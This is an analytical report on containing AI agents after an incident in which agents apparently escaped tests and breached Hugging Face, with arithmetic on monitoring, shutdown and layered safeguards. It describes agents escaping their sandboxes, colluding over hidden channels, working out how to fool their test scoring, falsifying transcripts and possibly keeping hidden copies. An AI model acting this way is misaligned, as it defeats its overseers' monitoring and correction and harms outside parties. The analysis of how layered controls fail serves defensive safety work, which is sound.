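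Nearly all of this evidence comes from OpenAI. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research studied the agents' behaviour, but their agreement with OpenAI did not cover the effectiveness of its safeguards or its planned fixes (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They also did not confirm the claims in OpenAI's report.

### What OpenAI changed

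OpenAI changed its isolation first. It now requires high-risk code from models to run in virtual machines, with independent network limits around the virtual machine and around the wider cluster of computers. High-risk workloads may not reach the internet directly or through another service, except for a tightly controlled service that provides stored web content. These changes lengthen *P* and address transitive reach. OpenAI is also isolating or replacing the shared services that agents can still contact.

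To shorten *D*, OpenAI greatly expanded its monitoring of the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The company already monitored much of its internal coding this way, but not the tests in which the incident occurred. It now requires this monitoring for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It is also adding sensors on individual machines, alarms for unusual volumes of traffic, and decoys that only a misbehaving agent should touch.

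Severe alerts now page staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is building tools that can stop every workload of a given type at once, and a mechanism to end a test if nobody answers the page. It has also promised to specify who may stop a test and who may approve a restart. Of these changes, this one is probably the most relevant to the decision of June 27.

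OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the resulting system, in which several layers of automated checks lead to a human response. For training runs and internal coding, the company is moving towards checks no more than 30 minutes apart, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a check finding something worrying, and the staff then have another 30 minutes to decide what to do. If every step took the full time, the agent could act for about 90 minutes. That is much shorter than nine days, but the two best models in the ExploitGym tests averaged less than an hour per successful exploit of a known flaw.

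The system can be much faster than this. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in September 2026 the system flagged a model within 15 minutes of it gaining unapproved internet access, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

OpenAI says that its new monitoring would have raised an alarm more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. When OpenAI replayed the recorded activity in October, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents had left their environment. If staff had then taken another 30 minutes to stop the tests, the agents would have needed to be about 30 times faster to breach Hugging Face before being stopped.

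The replay was probably an easier test than the next incident will be. OpenAI had already studied these agents in detail and used what it learned to make its monitors better at recognising similar behaviour. The recorded agents also could not react to the new monitor. The September case is better evidence of the system's speed because it happened during live training, but it is only one case, and an account like this would not include incidents the system missed.

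Models may also become harder to monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

### Automatic shutdown and false alarms

OpenAI's current rule lets an agent keep working while staff decide whether an alert is genuine. Software could instead pause the agent immediately and let a person decide whether to restart it. This would cut *R* from half an hour to seconds, and OpenAI says its eventual goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases. The main drawback is interrupted work, because most alarms will be false.

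Suppose a company has a thousand agents that each make a thousand requests a day. A monitor that wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand would produce 1,000 false alarms a day. If an attack occurs once every 1,000 days, there are a million false alarms for each attack. If each alarm pauses an agent at a cost of $20, the company would spend $20 million on false alarms for each attack, which makes no sense if an attack would cause $1 million of damage.

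Suppose a second, slower check discards 99% of the false alarms but keeps 95% of the real ones. The company would have ten false alarms a day and spend $200,000 on pauses for every attack, which is clearly worthwhile. However, if the first check catches 99% of attacks, the two together catch about 94% (0.99 × 0.95), and the second check adds to the detection time.

OpenAI's system makes a similar compromise. NDTV Profit reports that the first layer of OpenAI's system looks for patterns in a model's internal activity and tolerates false alarms so that it misses less. A second model reviews what the first layer flags, along with a random 5% of what it lets through, and an agent investigates the suspicious cases. Training runs and internal coding go straight to the second model.

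The right balance depends on the possible damage. If an escape could cost $100 million, pausing an agent for every unfiltered alarm would be worth the $20 million. The balance also depends on how much work each alarm stops. Pausing one agent for half an hour after each of the 1,000 daily alarms would lose 500 of 24,000 hours of work, or about 2%. But if each alarm stopped the whole fleet for half an hour, the agents would hardly run. A sensible system might automatically pause one agent after a weak alarm, and the whole fleet only after several agents trigger strong ones.

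Large shutdowns disrupt model training and safety testing. After the July incident, OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also paused its riskiest cyber tests after a separate incident. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it could resume most testing only around the start of October, after adding real-time monitoring and tighter internet controls. These tests show what a model can do, so stopping them for weeks also creates a safety risk.

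An automatic pause can also cause damage. Stopping an agent halfway through changing a server's settings could leave the server broken. An outsider who learned what triggers the monitor could put the trigger in bug reports to halt the company's agents repeatedly. The maintenance agent is fairly safe to pause because its fixes take effect only after review, but an agent that runs live servers would need a way to finish or undo its current step.

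The pause mechanism has to be out of the agent's reach, or the agent could disable it. It also needs a complete list of what to stop. OpenAI's staff reported on July 23 that they had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the incident, but later found another saved version still running and shut it down on July 29.

Security experts have long doubted that software can handle alarms alone. In *The Speed of Security*, Schneier (2003) argued that monitoring requires human intelligence and has to run all day, every day. Today's models can investigate an alarm far better than the software of 2003 could, but his argument for human intelligence still applies to restarting a paused agent, because a wrong decision can undo the benefit of the pause. The people deciding would need to avoid approving restarts out of habit.

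### Slowing agents down

A company can also lengthen *P* by limiting how fast its agents can act. The intrusion at Hugging Face involved "tens of thousands of automated actions", according to Fortune's *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). Suppose an attack needs 20,000 actions and a firewall allows each agent 60 outside requests per hour. One agent would need 333 hours, or about two weeks, enough even for the 72-hour defence. But a thousand agents working together would need only 20 minutes, so the company also has to limit the combined requests of all its agents.

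An hourly limit on requests slows only the actions that pass through the firewall. The agent can still think, read code and run programs inside its virtual machine at full speed. A skilled agent may also find an attack that needs only a few requests, which an hourly limit would barely delay. Rate limits are therefore most useful against agents that have to search widely or make repeated attempts.

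How much a rate limit slows an agent depends on how evenly the agent works. An agent that makes a thousand requests a day averages about 42 per hour, so it could finish its daily work under a limit of 60 per hour. But if it normally makes 600 requests in a single hour while testing a fix, the same work would take ten hours under that limit. A company that uses agents because they are fast would lose much of that benefit. It could instead allow bursts and raise an alarm when traffic is unusually heavy, but the defence would then depend on detection again.

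A better compromise is to delay only the most dangerous operations. Suppose a company can detect and stop an attack within 90 minutes, and its executor waits two hours before it changes the login system or opens a connection to a new address. If a maintenance agent made a thousand requests a day and 1% were of this kind, ten would wait and the rest would go through immediately. The agent could do other work in the meantime, but two hours would be too long during an emergency repair.

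Such a waiting period stays the same length as agents get faster, whereas the time they need to find a flaw shrinks. The safeguard fails if the agent can bypass or take over the executor, or if no monitor or person recognises within those two hours that the request is harmful. A tamper-evident ledger can prove when the agent made the request, but the executor will still carry out the request if nobody examines it in time.

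## Combining boundaries with monitoring

An isolated machine, a delay on dangerous operations and a monitor can each fail, but an agent may have to defeat all of them to do serious harm. AI control relies heavily on these safeguards being unlikely to fail at the same time.

Suppose the maintenance agent has to get past three layers: the schema checker, the firewall, and a monitor that can block a request. Suppose also that each layer fails in 10% of attempts. If the failures are independent, meaning that one layer's failure doesn't change the others' chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

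Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give a more extreme example. Ten independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail at once in one of every ten billion cases. If the ten always failed together, the chance would be 10%, and nine of them would add nothing. Dung and Mai discuss ways of training safe models, but the same arithmetic applies to infrastructure.

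### Causes that defeat several layers

A common-cause failure is one event or flaw that defeats several safeguards together. Suppose that in 2% of attempts the agent gains control of an administrator account that manages all three layers. The chance that every layer fails is now

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 2.1%,

about 21 times as high as before. Adding a fourth layer under the same account would reduce it only to 2.01%, while halving the risk to the account would reduce it to 1.1%. No amount of redundancy can bring the total below the probability of the common cause, as Jones (2025), in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA conference paper, points out.

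When several components fail together, reliability engineers look for the root cause, which explains why a component failed, and the coupling factor, which explains why the same cause affected the others. Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* describes the search for coupling factors as a search for similarities, such as the same software, maintenance staff or location. The table applies this to an enforcement layer.

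| What the layers share | How one failure could defeat them all | A way to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | One stolen key opens the firewall's settings and the monitor's | Give each layer its own key and store the keys apart |
| Host kernel | One kernel flaw gives the agent control of everything on the machine | Run the monitor and recorder on other machines, with a different operating system |
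| Administrator account | Whoever controls it can loosen the schema and silence the alarms | Divide the layers between accounts, and require two people for major changes |
| Supporting service | A compromised update service sends bad software to every layer | Use separate services, or update one layer at a time |

Supporting services are easy to overlook because they don't enforce anything themselves, yet flaws in shared infrastructure contributed to OpenAI's July 2026 incident.

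A common cause doesn't always defeat the layers at the same moment. In Rausand's example, humidity makes every gas detector in a room more likely to fail, but the failures may be far apart in time. If an overdue update leaves the same flaw in the firewall and the monitor, an agent may exploit the firewall first. Staff who notice the breach could then repair the monitor in time, provided they check it for the same flaw.

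### The beta-factor model

Engineers often estimate the effect of common causes with the beta-factor model. It divides a component's failure rate *λ* into *λ*₁, the rate of failures that affect only that component, and *λ*₂, the rate of failures from a shared cause:

*λ* = *λ*₁ + *λ*₂ and *β* = *λ*₂ / *λ*.

Beta (*β*) is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. If each of three layers fails in 10% of attempts, the chance that all three fail is roughly 0.1*β* + (0.1 × (1 − *β*))³. The table compares three layers with ten.

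| Beta | Three layers all fail | Ten layers all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 0.00000001% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 0.59% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 1.07% | 1% |
| 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

Seven extra layers hardly help, even when beta is only 5%. The administrator account in the earlier example corresponds to a beta of about 17%.

Jones estimates that common causes typically account for a tenth of all failures. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 has a checklist for estimating this share, called beta, at a particular plant, with about 40 questions on topics such as physical separation and staff training. According to Rausand, the checklist gives values between 0.5% and 5% for the computers that make decisions, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and the devices that carry out those decisions. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues,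 2022) adapts the beta-factor model to software in digital control systems.

These figures probably understate beta for a capable agent, because an agent, unlike humidity, might search for a weakness that disables every detector. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) describes an attacker who wants to break into several servers. If each server has its own strong password, the attacker's work grows in proportion to the number of servers, but if the attacker finds a defect that opens all of them, the extra servers add almost no work. Beta depends on the attacker's abilities as well as the system's design, so a figure from tests with one model may not apply to the next.

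The model also assumes that a shared cause disables every layer, so it leaves out a flaw that defeats only two layers of three. It doesn't cover cascades either, in which an agent defeats one layer and uses what it finds there to defeat another. A company can reduce the risk of cascades by making sure that no layer holds another's credentials.

### Layers with different weaknesses

A company could do better than independence by choosing layers with opposite weaknesses. Littlewood and Strigini analyse two detectors that watch for the same attacks. Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the detectors' average chances of missing an attack, and let *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ be their chances of missing a particular one. The chance that both miss the next attack is

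*m*₁ × *m*₂ + cov(*θ*₁, *θ*₂).

The covariance, cov, is positive if the detectors tend to miss the same attacks and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. Suppose there are two equally common types of attack, A and B, and each detector misses 10% of attacks on average. In the first row below, both detectors miss 19% of type A and 1% of type B. In the last row, one detector has these rates reversed.

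| The detectors' weaknesses | Both miss type A | Both miss type B | Both miss the next attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 3.6% | 0.01% | 1.8% |
| Unrelated | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Opposite | 0.19% | 0.19% | 0.19% |

The difference is larger against an agent that knows the detectors' weaknesses. If both detectors are weak against type A attacks, the agent can use only type A and escape detection 3.6% of the time. If the detectors have opposite weaknesses, switching attack types doesn't improve the agent's chances of escaping detection.

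Opposite weaknesses, or even independent ones, are hard to achieve when AI models do the monitoring and write the enforcement software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which five coding agents, running on 23 different models, wrote 48 versions of the same program. Many versions failed on the same inputs. The paper also cites evidence that models' errors become more correlated as they become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models that resemble it. Different models can still be worth using. Littlewood and Strigini note that in earlier experiments, systems that combined several versions of a program were much more reliable on average than a single version, even though the versions' failures were far from independent.

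The outside researchers who investigated the July incident ran into this problem. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to read it, including one that had taken part in the attack. The researchers don't believe this agent deceived them, but they couldn't confirm that.

### Repeated attempts

A 0.1% chance of failure is low for one attempt, but an agent can try many times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds is

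1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Monitoring can greatly reduce this, even if it misses most attempts. Let *s* be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *d* the chance that staff detect a failed attempt and end the series. The series can then end in only two ways, and the chance that it ends in success is

*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *d*).

If *s* is 0.1% and *d* is 5%, the agent has about a 2% chance of getting through the boundary before it is caught. Staff typically stop it after about 20 attempts. This is the best quantitative argument for combining boundaries with monitoring, since neither has to be very good. In this example the monitor misses 95% of attempts, and without it the agent would have a 63% chance of getting through within 1,000 attempts.

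Combining boundaries with monitoring is much less effective when a common cause can make both fail. In the last column of the table, each attempt is assumed to have an independent 2% chance of triggering the common cause.

| Chance of detecting and stopping each failed attempt | Layers fail independently (*s* = 0.1%) | With the common cause (*s* = 2.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0%, with 1,000 attempts | 63% | Almost 100% |
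| 1% | 9% | 68% |
| 5% | 2% | 30% |
| 20% | 0.5% | 10% |

A separate 2% chance on each attempt would suit a common cause such as an administrator who occasionally leaves an account open. But a software flaw is either there or not, and repeated attempts don't make it more likely to exist. If there is a 2% chance that the layers share a flaw that the agent is certain to find, the total chance of success with 5% detection is about 4%, rather than 30%.

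### When monitoring cannot end the series

The 2% result assumes that failed attempts leave traces, but much of what an agent does to prepare an attack looks like ordinary work. If only one failed attempt in 50 left a trace, a monitor that detected 5% of those traces would catch only 0.1% of all failed attempts. The agent would then have about a 50% chance of eventually succeeding if it could keep trying until it was caught.

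Traces also have to be genuine. Greenblatt, who investigated the July incident with Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, reports that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts the three examined. The falsifications they found were small tests, but they couldn't rule out having missed others. This is a good reason to record traces with a system that no agent can access.

Someone also has to act on an alarm. If staff stopped the agent after only one in five detections, perhaps because they mistook the rest for ordinary testing, *d* would fall from 5% to 1% and the agent's chance of eventually succeeding would rise from 2% to 9%.

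The calculation also assumes that detection stops every copy of the agent. Suppose 100 copies each make a series of attempts, and an alarm stops only the copy that triggered it. Each copy has a 2% chance of success, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 86%. If the first alarm stopped all of them immediately, that chance would stay close to 2%.

Even a complete shutdown can come too late if the copies work in parallel. If 1,000 copies each make one attempt before anyone responds, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. The monitor would detect about 50 of the failures, but those alarms would not prevent a success. Limiting how many agents can run at once gives staff more time to respond to the first alarm.

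Finally, the calculation assumes that copies don't learn from one another. If a fresh copy makes each attempt but leaves notes for the next, the chance of success might be 0.1% on the first attempt, 0.2% on the second, 0.3% on the third, and so on. With the same 5% chance of detection on each attempt, the chance of eventual success would rise from 2% to about 22%. A single agent that learns from its own failures has the same advantage while it keeps running.

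In July, about 1,200 agent copies that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another shared what they learned, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. Greenblatt's investigation found that they divided up research on how to fool the software that scored their tests. They reached some milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. They also duplicated work and had conflicts, so it is hard to tell how much the cooperation helped overall.

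*The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) describes agents that risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. They volunteered for these experiments and ended their own runs early. Stopping the copy that sets off an alarm may achieve little in such a group, because the others keep what it learned. Cotra also found that the agents had several separate channels, so closing the main message board might not have stopped them from communicating.

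A company can give each copy of an agent its own storage and its own read-only set of software components, and erase its working memory after each task. However, maintenance agents that all read and change the same code could still leave messages for each other in comments, or write longer ones in the free-text field in their schema. Reviewers could look for such messages, or the company could assign each project to one agent at a time, though this would also reduce how much useful knowledge the agents share.

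### A design that assumes a compromised agent

Podala Narasimha's October 2026 design for agents that manage servers through Kubernetes shows how a company might combine several layers. It assumes that an attacker fully controls the agent and can choose every tool it uses and every value it supplies, so the limits have to work outside the agent.

| Layer | What still limits a compromised agent |
|---|---|
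| Identity | The agent has its own short-lived credentials, which staff can revoke |
| Authorisation | Kubernetes rejects forbidden changes, such as deleting a live program |
| Isolation | Code that the agent writes runs in a temporary sandbox, with extra protection for the host's kernel |
| Network | The agent can contact only approved addresses |
| Tools | A gateway checks each request and its values, and limits the rate of requests |
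| Data | Passwords and keys stay on other servers, and tools remove secrets from their results |
| Detection | Software outside the sandbox stops forbidden actions and raises alarms |

Suppose an attacker gets the agent to write a program that tries to steal credentials and take over the physical machine. The sandbox contains no credentials, the program would have to get through the extra protection to attack the host's kernel, and the network layer gives it nowhere to send stolen data. Podala Narasimha acknowledges that a flaw in the isolation software remains a risk.

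The design also covers agents that cause harm by mistake. For example, an agent might keep restarting a program when the fault is in a database, making the problem worse each time. A fixed limit on changes stops the agent after a few restarts and passes the problem to a person. Podala Narasimha considers runaway loops like this the most likely harm in practice, because they require no attacker.

Staff can disable an agent with a single rehearsed action that revokes its credentials and cuts off its network access. Because every action with an outside effect has to pass through the gateway or Kubernetes, revoking the credentials should be enough even if the agent keeps running. However, the design gives each agent its own identity, so a company with a thousand copies would need a way to revoke all their credentials at once.

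Nobody has reported testing the proposed design as a whole. Podala Narasimha's claim that at least two layers address each of ten kinds of threat is based on judgement rather than measurement. The layers could also fail together. They all rely on the software that runs the Kubernetes cluster, and an administrator with full control of the cluster could weaken most of them. If the same engineers write the rules for the gateway and for Kubernetes, they may overlook the same dangerous operation in both places.

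Podala Narasimha suggests testing each layer by switching off the ones above it and checking that it can prevent the harm alone. Such tests would measure how often each layer fails, but not how often the layers fail together, so a company would also need to attack the complete system. If the true failure rate were 2.1% per attempt, about 140 independent test attacks would have a 95% chance of including at least one success. Showing that the rate was no higher than 0.1% would take about 3,000 attacks with no successes. An automated attacker could make that many attempts, but the result would apply only to agents no more capable than the attacker.

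### Whether better security is enough

Some security practitioners regard the July incident as a known problem that existing security practices can address. In Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests*, Snehal Antani of Horizon3.ai and Evan Peña of Armadin recommend treating agents like insider threats by limiting their permissions and recording everything they do on the network. Both companies build agents for security work. Antani's team saw an agent stray beyond its test environment as early as 2019, and he dismissed the AI laboratories' warnings as "fear-mongering". This experience supports basic precautions, but an agent from 2019 is weak evidence about the most capable agents of late 2026.

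Cotra is much less confident in security controls. She told Axios that focusing solely on securing test environments is a "losing battle" because agents will be much more capable in six months and, if their motives haven't changed, will try their hardest to find holes.

The repeated-attempt formula partly supports this view. Suppose more capable agents double each layer's failure rate from 10% to 20%. The chance that all three independent layers fail rises from 0.1% to 0.8%, and the agent's chance of eventual success rises from 2% to about 14%. To bring that chance back to 2%, the company would have to detect and stop 40% of failed attempts instead of 5%. Defenders can also use stronger models to find and repair flaws, so the layers may improve as the agents do. But if a company leaves its controls unchanged, they will probably become less effective with each new model.

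Cotra's argument depends on both what agents can do and what they try to do. If only one agent in 50 tried to escape, a 14% chance of success would mean that each agent had about a 0.3% chance of escaping. Better alignment could greatly reduce the risk even if the boundaries stayed the same. But many copies of one model may share a motive. In July, more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack joined it. A company with 1,000 such agents can't assume that most of them would stay out of an attack.

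A company also can't assume that several alignment methods will fail independently. Dung and Mai compared seven methods with seven conditions under which they might fail, and tentatively concluded that many of the methods would fail under the same conditions. Their analysis is theoretical, so it can't show how often this would happen.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* accepts that boundaries aren't enough, and divides the company's response between containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. Cotra wants AI companies, researchers and governments to go further by agreeing on minimum standards for training models that aren't motivated to cheat, and enforcing those standards uniformly. In late August, she also made a personal forecast that within six months the strongest agents would probably be able to keep hidden copies of themselves running inside an AI company.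 The six months have not yet passed. If she is right, an alarm might no longer end a series of attempts, because staff can't shut down copies they don't know about.
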